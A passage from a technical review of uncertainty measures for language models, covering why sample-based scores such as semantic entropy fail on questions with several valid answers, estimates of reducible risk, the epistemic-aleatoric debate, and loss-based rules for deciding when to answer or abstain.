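−α log α − (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(K − 1)] = δ

because the entropy is largest when the other K − 1 answers share the remaining probability equally. With four possible answers and an entropy of 1.0, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.67, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.40.

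Low entropy makes high epistemic uncertainty unlikely, but can't rule it out. If H(p) ≤ δ, with δ no larger than log 2, the top answer has a probability of at least γ, where −γ log γ − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ) = δ. If the top answer is right, EU is at most −log γ, which is small. If it is wrong, EU is at least −log(1 − γ), which is large. Each such error adds a lot to the model's average loss over all questions, L̄, so a model with a small average loss can't make many of them:

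Pr(EU ≤ −log γ | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L̄ / [−log(1 − γ) · Pr(H(p) ≤ δ)]

For example, an entropy of at most 0.325 means that γ is 0.9. If the average loss is 0.3 and 80% of the questions have an entropy this low, at least 84% of those questions have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11 or less. If the average loss is 1.5, this is guaranteed for only 19% of them. So when a model gets most of an exam wrong, there is little reason to trust its answers even if they are unanimous.

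### Why several valid answers remove the guarantee

When a question has several valid answers, a model can have high entropy because it spreads probability across all of them. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from the model's distribution p alone can distinguish this case from high entropy due to a lack of knowledge. For any p over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty is zero under one possible true distribution and at least log K under another.

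The proof compares two cases. If p* equals p, the divergence is zero. If p* puts all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p, the divergence is at least log K, because p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. The samples have the same distribution in both cases, and so does any score computed from them.

This is a worst-case result, and part of it holds even when there is one right answer, since unanimous responses can be right or wrong. When there are several valid answers, the guarantee for high scores is lost too. The difficulty comes less from ambiguity itself than from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. If a user asks for the result of a fair coin toss, we know that p* is an even split. A model that answers "heads" 90% of the time then has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.51, and one that answers "heads" half the time has none, so for this question low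 entropy indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

The impossibility result applies to the minimum Bayes risk under every loss, because the risk is also a function of p. Of the two guarantees for questions with one right answer, the first has a counterpart in the inequality R(â) ≤ R(t), which Tomov and colleagues proved for task forms and which requires only that the loss be symmetric. The second carries over exactly to right-or-wrong loss, because a risk of at most 0.1 means the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9.

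For graded losses, only a weaker version of the second guarantee holds. Suppose a model's responses are off by two years on average over all questions, and 80% of the questions have low scores. Then at most 2/(0.8 × 10), or a quarter, of the low-scoring questions can have responses that are off by ten years or more on average. The average error used in this calculation has to be measured on questions with known answers.

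Comparing several models doesn't avoid the problem. If three models each always name a different desert animal, they disagree as much as possible even though all of them are right. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method of comparing models may do worse on questions with many distinct correct answers.

### A test with estimated answer distributions

Testing this theory requires questions for which p* is known. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) provides questions that clearly call for several answers, and the older dataset AmbigQA contains questions with several plausible answers, often because they can be read in more than one way. Tomov and colleagues reworded the questions to ask for a single answer, for example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and estimated p* from how often each answer is stated in English Wikipedia.

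To do this, they searched 65 million passages for those containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer. A language model then checked whether each matching passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, close to an even split. They dropped questions if any answer had a count of zero. The resulting sets are MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553.

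The table shows how well semantic entropy ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. TriviaQA is the dataset with one right answer per question. The scores are concordances, meaning the probability that the question with higher semantic entropy in a pair also has higher epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Gemma 3 parameters | TriviaQA | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
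|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

For the 12-billion-parameter model, concordance fell from 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on MAQA\*. It fell less on AmbigQA\*, where one answer dominates the counts for many questions. Probes on the models' internal activations did little better on MAQA\*, at 0.56 to 0.65. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked epistemic uncertainty worse than chance, as expected from the coin example.

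On MAQA\*, the score gets worse as the model gets better. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the answers and guesses widely, so its high entropy reflects ignorance, while a larger model's entropy more often reflects several answers it knows. The experiment did not include the minimum Bayes risk, but under right-or-wrong loss there is no reason to expect it to do much better than semantic entropy.

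### Is frequency a fair standard of truth?

The argument for using Wikipedia counts is that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text, so more training could in principle remove any departure from them. Earlier studies found that models' answer probabilities correlate with such counts. Replacing Wikipedia with either of two large collections of training text changed the estimated distributions only slightly, and the concordance for the 12-billion-parameter model on MAQA\* stayed between 0.53 and 0.55.

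These checks show that different collections of text agree with one another, but not that frequency is the right standard. For example, how often Wikipedia mentions metformin is a poor guide to how often a doctor should prescribe it. Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach text frequencies as training data grows. Chen and colleagues object more generally that nobody can observe the uncertainty a model ought to express.

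A more practical objection is that the standard penalises models for being consistent. Suppose the four desert animals are equally frequent in Wikipedia, and a model always answers "camel". Every answer is right, but the divergence from the even split is about 2.1 under the experiment's rule that answers missing from the samples get a probability of 0.01. A model would get the same value on a question with one right answer if it gave that answer only about one time in eight. Instruction-tuned models often settle on one answer. In the experiment, their entropy was zero on most questions, and their average epistemic uncertainty was higher than before tuning.

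The experiment therefore measures whether scores can detect a mismatch between two distributions. This matters to someone who uses a model to simulate a range of answers, but a user who asks for one desert animal needs to know whether the answer is valid.

### Do the scores still find wrong answers?

To test this, Goloburda and colleagues took questions from MAQA and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. The first version has a single right answer. The second has several right answers and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?" Human annotators checked and often rewrote the questions, which left 539 triplets. GPT-5 judged whether each answer to the first two versions was right. A response to the third counted as correct only if the model asked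 for clarification or declined to answer.

The comparison covered 16 scores on five models from 2024 and 2025. One score, called consistency, is an answer's average dissimilarity to the other samples, so it is an expected loss. Another, the degree-matrix score, is an average pairwise loss. The table gives PRR averaged over the models, with up to 75% of the answers rejected.

| Score | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three versions |
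|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 uncertainty scores did worse on average when questions had several valid answers, because correct answers then scored higher and were harder to tell apart from wrong ones. Token probabilities have the same problem. If N answers are equally good and equally probable, each has a probability of 1/N, so −log p rises to log N without any loss of knowledge. In older models, Yang and colleagues found that as the number of valid answers rose, the highest token probability fell, but the combined probability of the top five tokens hardly changed.

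The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. This table gives the change in PRR from questions with one right answer to questions with several.

| Model | Consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.490 → 0.479 | 0.611 → 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.519 → 0.424 | 0.605 → 0.484 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.467 → 0.498 | 0.533 → 0.530 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.682 → 0.290 | 0.743 → 0.237 |
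| GPT-4.1 | 0.395 → 0.237 | 0.454 → 0.252 |

Most of the fall comes from the two strongest models, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models are hardly affected. This fits the results for Gemma on MAQA\*, although the two experiments use different definitions of error. The values for GPT-4.1 are uncertain because it got only 28 of the single-answer questions and 44 of the multi-answer questions wrong. Still, both experiments suggest that the problem grows as models learn more, so it is probably worse for today's leading models than for the ones tested.

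Unclear questions cause the opposite error. The models nearly always picked one reading and answered it, and these answers scored lower than wrong answers to clear questions. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two asked at most 3.5% of the time. The prompt's instruction to provide only the answer in one sentence probably contributed to this. A chat model without that instruction might ask more often.

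Results from medicine also suggest that disagreement between samples detects unclear questions poorly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, had GPT-4o make exam questions vague, for instance by removing clinical details. Semantic entropy separated the vague versions from the clear ones with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.62 across four models and three exams.

### Asking for all valid answers

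If a question has a short, complete list of answers, the user can ask for the whole list. The full set is then the only right answer, so the guarantee for high scores applies again. A model that has learned the fire triangle should output {heat, fuel, oxygen} every time, which gives a risk of zero under a set loss such as the Hamming distance.

Yang and colleagues found that agreement between such lists still helps predict correctness. They drew five responses per question from five models, including GPT-4, and measured the average pairwise similarity of the responses. This similarity predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.787 on questions with one answer and 0.781 on questions with several. But they graded each list by the share of its items that were correct, so the test doesn't show whether agreement helps detect missing items.

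Nobody can list every desert animal, and two good lists may have different endings. A user who wants only one animal can still learn something from the lists by changing the loss. Let the loss of answering a be 1 if a sampled list S leaves it out and 0 if the list includes it. If q_a is the share of lists that include a, then

R(a) = 1 − q_a

If all ten sampled lists include the camel and six include the gecko, the risk is 0 for "camel" and 0.4 for "gecko". The value for "camel" is what the user wants, but the value for "gecko" is probably too high, because a list that stops after ten animals can omit geckos without implying that they don't live in the desert. The method therefore works better for picking a safe answer than for judging an unusual one that the system has already given.

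### Sampling clarified versions of the question

When a question is unclear, we can generate several clarified versions and sample answers to each. Suppose a user asks when "the bridge" opened, and the model always answers 1932 if the question names the Sydney Harbour Bridge and 1937 if it names the Golden Gate Bridge. The risk within each reading is zero. If we pool the answers with equal weight, the right-or-wrong risk is 0.5 and the risk under absolute error is 2.5 years, all of it due to the missing name. Looking up opening dates would not reduce this risk, but asking the user which bridge they mean would.

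The method depends on generating the interpretation the user had in mind, which is hard if the question refers to something only the user knows. It also doesn't help with clear questions that have several answers however one phrases them, such as Yang and colleagues' example, "What are the renewable energy sources?"

Liu and colleagues measured how much clarification might improve accuracy. They trained a probe to recognise vague questions from a model's activations and replaced each question it flagged with the original clear version. Accuracy rose by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the exam. These figures are optimistic, since real users may not be able to supply the missing details. The accuracy test also contained only vague questions, so needless requests for clarification could not lower the score. The probe's AUROC of 0.89 to nearly 1.00 may be partly due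 to GPT-4o's rewriting style, which real users' vague questions would not share.

### Scoring validity instead of agreement

Alternatively, a judge model could assign a loss of 0 to any two responses that can both be right, such as "camel" and "scorpion". The risk for the desert question then falls to zero. But "polar bear" and "penguin" don't rule each other out either, so a model that named only polar animals might also get a risk of zero, even though all its answers were wrong. Differences between such responses would no longer be evidence of error, so that evidence would have to come from another source.

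Goloburda and colleagues tested a stated-confidence score, which they obtained by showing the model its answer and asking for the probability that its guess was correct. This score never compares samples, so it should not penalise variety. Yet it had the largest fall of all 16 scores on questions with several valid answers. PRR fell from 0.855 to 0.295 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.764 to 0.076 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

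The prompt's wording may be part of the problem, since asking whether a guess is "correct" could suggest that only one answer is. Asking whether the guess is among the acceptable answers might work better, but this was not tested. Checking the answer against an outside source avoids the problem, because a reference work on deserts can confirm the camel without ruling out the scorpion.

### Correcting the score for predicted ambiguity

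A system can also keep its existing score and learn to rely on it less when a question looks ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that uncertainty scores track errors closely on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. They therefore trained one small network, E_u, to predict errors from the scores on unambiguous questions, and another, E_a, for ambiguous questions. If â is the predicted probability that a question is ambiguous, the combined prediction is

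(1 − â) · E_u + â · E_a

A second version trains a single network and adds a multiple of â to its output.

For Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, the combined prediction raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. PRR rose much less when the networks already had all six of the study's uncertainty scores, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA.

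Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the true labels, with which semantic entropy reached only 0.471 and 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The ambiguity predictor is not very accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, so a likelier explanation is that it also picks up other signs of error. The weakest of the six scores on TriviaQA rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity and fell slightly to 0.196 with the true labels. The gains with true labels, 0.05 and 0.03 for semantic entropy, are therefore a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

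In one of their examples, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 and 21, where 21 is the number of levels before the difficulty stops rising. The network predicted a 73.8% chance of error from semantic entropy alone. The corrected prediction was 0.0%, although the question's estimated probability of being ambiguous was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for an unambiguous question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

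## Separating the uncertainty that more information could remove

Suppose a user is about to toss a coin and asks a model which side will land up. In one case, the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. In the other, the coin is fair and equally likely to have come from either of two mints. A well-calibrated model answers "heads" half the time in both cases, so the minimum risk under right-or-wrong loss is 0.5 for both coins. Looking at the first coin would reduce that risk to zero, but learning which mint made the second would leave it at 0.5.

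### Reducible risk

Let z be something the user might learn before answering, p(z) its probability, and R(a | z) the expected loss of an answer a once the user knows z. The reducible risk is the smallest expected loss now, minus the smallest expected loss after learning z, averaged over what z might turn out to be:

reducible risk = min_a R(a) − Σ_z p(z) · min_a R(a | z)

Looking removes all the risk for the trick coin, so its reducible risk is 0.5. The fair coin still has a risk of 0.5 whichever mint made it, so its reducible risk is 0.

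Most cases lie in between. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. The total risk is still 0.5, and learning the bias would leave a risk of 0.2, so the reducible risk is 0.3. A single trial toss removes less. If it lands heads, the chance that the coin favours heads rises to 0.8, and the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The remaining risk is 0.32, so one toss removes 0.18. Three tosses remove 0.24. How much of the risk is reducible therefore depends on what information is available.

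How much of the uncertainty is reducible also depends on the loss. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 60% of the time, and the two are equally likely. "Heads" is the best guess in both cases, so the probability of a wrong guess is 0.25 now and still (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25 after learning the bias. None of it is reducible. If the task is instead to report a probability, scored by logarithmic loss, learning the bias lowers the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.50, because the best probability to report changes. Information reduces expected loss only if it could change the answer. Decision theorists have long called this expected reduction the "expected value of sample information", as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out.

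Reducible risk is never negative because minimum risk is concave in the beliefs. The answer that is best now is still available after learning z, so choosing the best answer for each z can't do worse on average. This requires that beliefs after learning z average to the beliefs held before, which Bayes' rule guarantees.

Repeated answers to one prompt show only the current response distribution, so a score computed from that distribution alone cannot isolate the uncertainty that more information could remove. To isolate it, a user has to vary the prompt and see how the answers change, or ask for answers that contain more than one guess.

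### Letting the model invent examples

Wang and Holmes developed a procedure for prompts that contain worked examples, such as four English sentences with their Tamil translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. More examples might improve the translation, but they cost money or make the prompt very long. The procedure estimates how much they would help by having the model invent some:

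1. Generate a few new inputs that resemble the query. In the translation experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the query sentence in different words.
2. Have the model answer these inputs one at a time, adding each answer to the prompt before moving on to the next.
3. Sample several answers to the query from the longer prompt.
4. Repeat the first three steps with fresh invented examples.
5. Pool the answers from all rounds and compute their minimum expected loss. Then compute the minimum for each round separately, average these minimums, and subtract the average from the pooled value.

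Suppose a sentence contains a word with two possible translations, and a user runs five rounds of ten answers each. If three rounds use only the first translation and two use only the second, the pooled right-or-wrong risk is 0.4 and the risk within each round is 0, so the estimated reducible risk is 0.4. If every round instead has six answers with the first translation and four with the second, the pooled risk and the risk within each round are both 0.4, so the estimated reducible risk is 0.

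The invented examples show how far the model's answer depends on something the model is uncertain about, though they add no facts about the world. Suppose a model is told that a coin has the same face on both sides, but not which face. When asked about a second toss, it should repeat its first guess, because that guess implies which face the coin has. If the coin is fair, the second answer should not depend on the first. Wang and Holmes note that earlier methods used this idea by asking a model the same question twice in a row and measuring how strongly the two answers were related.

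If both parts of the subtraction use the same samples, the estimate can't be negative either, because the pool is an equal mixture of the rounds. But chance differences between rounds also count as reducible risk. For a fair coin and five rounds of seven answers, the estimate averages about 0.09, although the true value is 0. This error is largest when answers vary most, so it can rank queries with a lot of irreducible uncertainty too high.

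### When the estimate is right

The subtraction gives the reducible risk if the model behaves like a Bayesian learner. The pooled answers then follow the model's present predictions, because a Bayesian learner's predictions after invented examples average to its present ones. Wang and Holmes prove that, under some technical conditions, as the number of invented examples grows, the estimate approaches the risk that complete knowledge of the answer's distribution would remove. With only a few examples, the estimate is a lower bound, just as three tosses of the biased coin remove 0.24 of a possible 0.3. The bound is tighter if the invented inputs closely resemble the query. A user who can obtain only four real examples may care more about the smaller figure, because they can't remove the rest of the risk.

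Language models may not behave this way. A model might treat its own invented translations as reliable and become overconfident, or the longer prompt might shift its answers in one direction. The subtraction would still give a positive number or zero, but the pool would no longer represent the model's answers to the original prompt. Wang and Holmes cite their study with Fabian Falck, which found that the assumption held on synthetic numerical data for small numbers of invented examples. Users can also compare the pooled answers with answers to the original prompt. If they clearly differ, the assumption has failed.

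Even for a perfect Bayesian learner, the reducible risk can't exceed the total risk. A model that always gives the same false date has a total risk of 0, and therefore a reducible risk of 0, even though the archive would correct it. The estimate measures the value of information according to the model's beliefs, and the actual value may be very different.

The invented pairs can be worked examples, or clarifying questions and the replies a user might give. Inventing the replies helps when real ones take up someone's time.

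### A test on translation

Wang and Holmes tested the procedure in 2024 on translation from English to Tamil and Kurdish, with 500 sentences for each language. One system received 4 randomly chosen examples. The other received those 4 plus the 124 examples most similar to the sentence being translated, for a total of 128. Each system sampled 16 translations, used half as candidates and the other half to estimate the candidates' expected losses, and reported the candidate with the smallest expected loss. They measured quality with chrF, which counts shared strings of characters.

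The experiment compared three ways of choosing which sentences to pass to the expensive system: highest reducible risk, highest total risk, and chance. For each method, Wang and Holmes plotted the average quality of all 500 translations against the number of sentences passed on, and summarised the curve by the area under it. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, choosing by reducible risk gave a statistically significant improvement over chance on both languages. Choosing by total risk did not always improve on chance, probably because chrF penalises differences in wording, so a sentence with many good translations has a high total risk that extra examples can't remove.

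The table shows the area for reducible risk minus the area for total risk. The main figure is the median over 1,000 resamplings of the test sentences, and the range covers the middle half of the resampled differences.

| Model | Tamil | Kurdish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |

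Reducible risk has the higher median in all six tests, but the ranges are much narrower than the usual 95% intervals, so the evidence for any single row is weaker than it looks. For Gemini on Kurdish, the range includes zero. Both scores also beat chance by less with Gemini than with the GPT models. Wang and Holmes suggest that this is because Gemini's predicted losses were badly calibrated. This is plausible because the procedure relies on the same response distribution for the invented examples and the final answers.

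The estimate was only a proxy for the real benefit, since it used 4 invented examples per round, whereas the system with the longer prompt received 124 real ones. It also required 60 generations per sentence (five rounds of four invented translations and eight answers), not counting the rewriting. That much computation makes little sense if the aim is to avoid a somewhat longer prompt, but it could be worthwhile if the extra information comes from a paid translator or a licensed database.

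### Answers that are probability distributions

Another way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to ask the model for probabilities. If a user asks about tomorrow's weather, the model might reply that the chance of rain is 80%. This figure expresses how much the outcome depends on chance, and differences between repeated replies show the model's uncertainty about the figure. Tomov and colleagues had models list possible answers with their probabilities, used an entailment model to group equivalent answers, and summed the probabilities in each group.

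Let s be a sampled distribution and r the distribution the system reports. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(s, r) = Σ_k s_k · log(s_k / r_k)

with the sampled distribution first. This is the extra logarithmic loss from reporting r when outcomes follow s. If m is the mean of the sampled distributions and H is the entropy, expanding the logarithm and averaging over the samples gives

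E[KL(s, r)] = H(m) − E[H(s)] + KL(m, r)

Only the last term depends on r, and it is zero when r = m. The best report is therefore the mean, and the minimum risk is the entropy of the mean minus the mean entropy. The table applies this to three models that output a chance of rain. Where the table lists two figures, the model outputs each half the time.

| Stated chance of rain | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Minimum risk |
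|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

All three models have the same mean forecast, 50%. The one that always forecasts 50% is like someone predicting the toss of a fair coin, while the one that alternates between 100% and 0% is like someone who doesn't know whether their coin always lands heads or always lands tails.

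The order of the two distributions matters. With the reported distribution first, the loss is KL(r, s), and the best report is a rescaled geometric mean. This is the M-th root of the product of the M sampled probabilities for each outcome, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. If a model says 90% half the time and 50% half the time, the ordinary mean is 70% and the geometric mean is 75%. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the geometric mean is zero for any outcome to which even one distribution gives zero probability. A single "0% chance of rain" among twenty replies would then override the other nineteen. The alternating 100% and 0% forecasts would have infinite risk. It is easy to reverse the order by mistake when writing code, because Tomov and colleagues put the reported answer first in their general definition but second in their proof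 for this form.

They tested the score on questions with several valid answers, using answer frequencies as the reference distributions. It had the highest PRR for each of their four main models, ranging from 0.57 to 0.75, and led the next best score by 0.02 to 0.06. For the larger Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, it effectively tied with CoCoA, at 0.446 and 0.448.

Reporting the mean also brought the answers closer to the reference distributions. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the average divergence was 5.6, compared with 7.7 for the next-best way of choosing an answer. Both values are still very large, probably because the models often left out answers that appear in the reference. A mean of 20 distributions leaves out fewer answers than any one of them, which may explain much of the improvement.

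If t is the true distribution, the average of KL(s, t) over replies s is at least as large as the score, so a high score still implies a high average KL(s, t). This guarantee is weaker than with a symmetric loss because the extra loss a user suffers from relying on a reply s is KL(t, s), which the bound doesn't cover. As with other losses, a low score doesn't guarantee accuracy. Like entropy, the divergence also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Tomov and colleagues suggest replacing it with a Wasserstein distance to correct this, but have not tested the idea.

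### The dispute over epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The entropy of the mean minus the mean entropy is also the most widely used measure of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, where the distributions usually come from several versions of a model and the mean entropy serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use these two names, epistemic and aleatoric, for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the mean entropy of its current versions. These quantities can differ greatly. If every version gives a two-headed coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the mean entropy is 0.69, although a few tosses would remove nearly all of the uncertainty.

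They propose instead to specify the loss, how the model learns, and the source of new data. Together these determine how much the minimum risk should fall on average, whether or not the model is Bayesian. This reduction can be negative. A model that is certain a fair coin will land heads has a risk of 0, and after many real tosses its risk should rise to 0.5, so its "reducible" risk is −0.5. The procedure with invented examples would give 0, because the model would invent only heads. Tomov and colleagues prove that, if unlimited data would lead the model to the true distribution, the size of the change is at most the Wasserstein distance between the model's current distribution and the true one. In the coin example, that distance is also 0.5.

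Real future data are not available, so any estimate has to simulate them, and a model trained on little data simulates them badly. Bickford Smith and colleagues demonstrated this with very simple models for which they could calculate the true long-run fall in entropy. The usual epistemic measure estimated this fall poorly when the models had little training data, and improved with more. The researchers therefore recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of data and paying less attention to the infinite-data split.

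However, a poor estimate of the amount of reducible uncertainty can still be useful for ranking. In experiments where a system chose which data to label next, choosing by the epistemic measure led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be closer to the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the epistemic measure mainly tracks how much the model would learn from the next observation, which is what matters when choosing one observation at a time. This also makes it less surprising that four invented examples could help rank sentences for translation.

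Alamri and colleagues agree that the loss should determine the measure, but they keep the two parts and derive them from subjective risk. This is the expected loss of the report that would be best under the true distribution, scored on outcomes drawn from the model, whereas an ordinary test scores the model's report on outcomes drawn from the world. When averaged over several versions of a model, subjective risk splits into the distance between their mean prediction and the true distribution, the spread of the versions around that mean, and the average uncertainty within each version. Under logarithmic loss, the spread is the usual epistemic measure and the average uncertainty within versions is the usual aleatoric one.

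Suppose the loss is squared error, the true chance of rain is 60%, and two versions of a model put it at 90% and 50%. Their mean is 70%, so the distance from the truth contributes (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The spread between the two estimates contributes 0.04, and the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5 contributes 0.17. The three terms add up to a subjective risk of 0.22.

If the user will rely on one version picked at random, Alamri and colleagues count the 0.04 as epistemic. If the system reports the mean forecast of 70%, its uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which includes the 0.04. By convention, all 0.21 is aleatoric. So the label for the same disagreement between versions depends on how the system is built, even though no one has learned anything new about the weather.

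The remaining 0.01 matters most to anyone worried about confident errors. Alamri and colleagues discuss two other papers from 2026 that classify this distance from the truth as epistemic uncertainty and describe existing estimates as incomplete because they omit it. Alamri and colleagues instead treat it as a check against reality, separate from uncertainty. The choice of name makes little practical difference, because a score based on the model's responses omits this distance under either definition.

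The labels can cause confusion when a paper reverses them. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write up to ten clarified versions of each question and drew ten answers to each version. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one version asks about teams and another about players. They computed entropy from the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between answers, as in kernel language entropy, and subtracted the average entropy within each version from the entropy of the pooled answers.

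Although the subtraction has the same form as the usual epistemic measure, they call the result aleatoric because it comes from the wording of the question rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. They call the entropy remaining within each version epistemic. Their reasoning is sensible, but a reader who goes by the formula would swap the two terms. The part they call aleatoric is the easiest to remove if the user can answer a clarifying question.

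The measure detected ambiguity fairly well. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, it separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.69 for Phi-4 and 0.60 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.53 and 0.46 for semantic entropy. On a set of artificial instructions, it reached 0.86 for both models, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 for semantic entropy. But the measure used up to 100 answers per question, while semantic entropy used ten.

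In practice, identifying the missing information is more useful than classifying the uncertainty. A clarifying question helps if the user hasn't said which bridge they mean, but not if the bridge is clear and the model is unsure of the date. An archive search helps in the second case but not the first. A system that can do either should estimate the reducible risk separately for each, conditioning once on invented user replies and once on invented archive entries. It should then obtain the real information for a sample of questions and compare the actual fall in loss with the predicted one. The translation experiment tested whether the estimates ranked sentences usefully, but not whether they predicted the size of the improvement.

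## Deciding when to answer, abstain or pass the question on

Because expected loss is in the units of the task, a user can compare it directly with the cost of not answering. Let c be the loss from abstaining. Abstaining is then one more allowed answer, with an expected loss of c whatever the truth is, and the decision rule is:

answer with â if R(â) ≤ c, and abstain otherwise

Suppose a historian considers a trip to the archive as bad as an error of 3 years. Under absolute error, the risk for the first bridge is 5.3 years, so the system should abstain. For the second bridge it is 0.5 years, so the system should answer. In a quiz where a wrong answer loses one point and a pass loses half a point, the system should answer 1932 for the first bridge, because the risk is 0.4 points. The entropy of the same answers, 0.90, isn't enough to make either decision, because the loss from abstaining isn't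 measured in units of entropy.

If the question goes to someone else, c is the price of asking that person plus the expected loss from their answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company €200 and an expert charges €30. If the expert is always right, the system should answer when its chance of error is at most 30/200 = 0.15. If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, passing the question on costs €40 and the threshold rises to 0.20. Experts probably make more mistakes on the questions that the model finds hard, so using their average error rate may make c too low. When the alternative is to give the same model more information, the decision should depend on the reducible risk.

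When only a fixed number of answers can be reviewed, as when an editor has time for 50, a good ranking is enough. Daheim and colleagues used expected similarity to decide which German-to-English translations to withhold, and averaging it over all the samples worked slightly better than using only the chosen translation's expected similarity. When the candidates came from beam search, the score from a single model failed completely, probably because those candidates are too alike.

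### Correcting the score on labelled questions

The abstention rule is only as good as the calibration of the predicted losses. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error ranged from 3% to 80%. Overconfidence was worst where the models made the most errors.

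Anyone with labelled questions can correct the score:

1. Split the questions at random into three parts.
2. On the first part, fit a curve that gives the average observed loss for each predicted loss.
3. On the second part, try several thresholds and keep the one with the lowest total cost, counting c for each abstention.
4. On the third part, compare predicted and observed losses separately for each type of question.

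*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to fit the curve. The first sorts the questions into bins by score and uses the average quality in each bin. The second, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction. Binning is simpler, but it gives every question in a bin the same corrected value.

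Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs 0.2, and the first part contains 1,000 questions with ten samples each.

| Predicted loss | Questions | Wrong answers | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 40 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 or 0.2 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 or 0.4 | 150 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 or more | 150 | 105 | 0.70 |

Without correction, the system answers whenever the predicted loss is at most 0.2. It gives 90 wrong answers and abstains 300 times, for a total loss of 90 + 60 = 150. The corrected loss for the second row is 0.25, which is more than the loss of 0.2 for abstaining, so the corrected rule answers only when the score is 0. Its total loss is 40 + 100 = 140. Answering everything would give a total loss of 255, and answering nothing would give 200.

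In the second part, 250 of 500 questions have a score of 0, with 22 wrong answers, and 100 have a score of 0.1 or 0.2, with 23 wrong answers. Answering only the first group gives a total loss of 72, and answering both gives 75, so the lower threshold is again slightly better. Small errors in the threshold add little loss, because the questions near it lead to about the same loss whether or not the model answers them.

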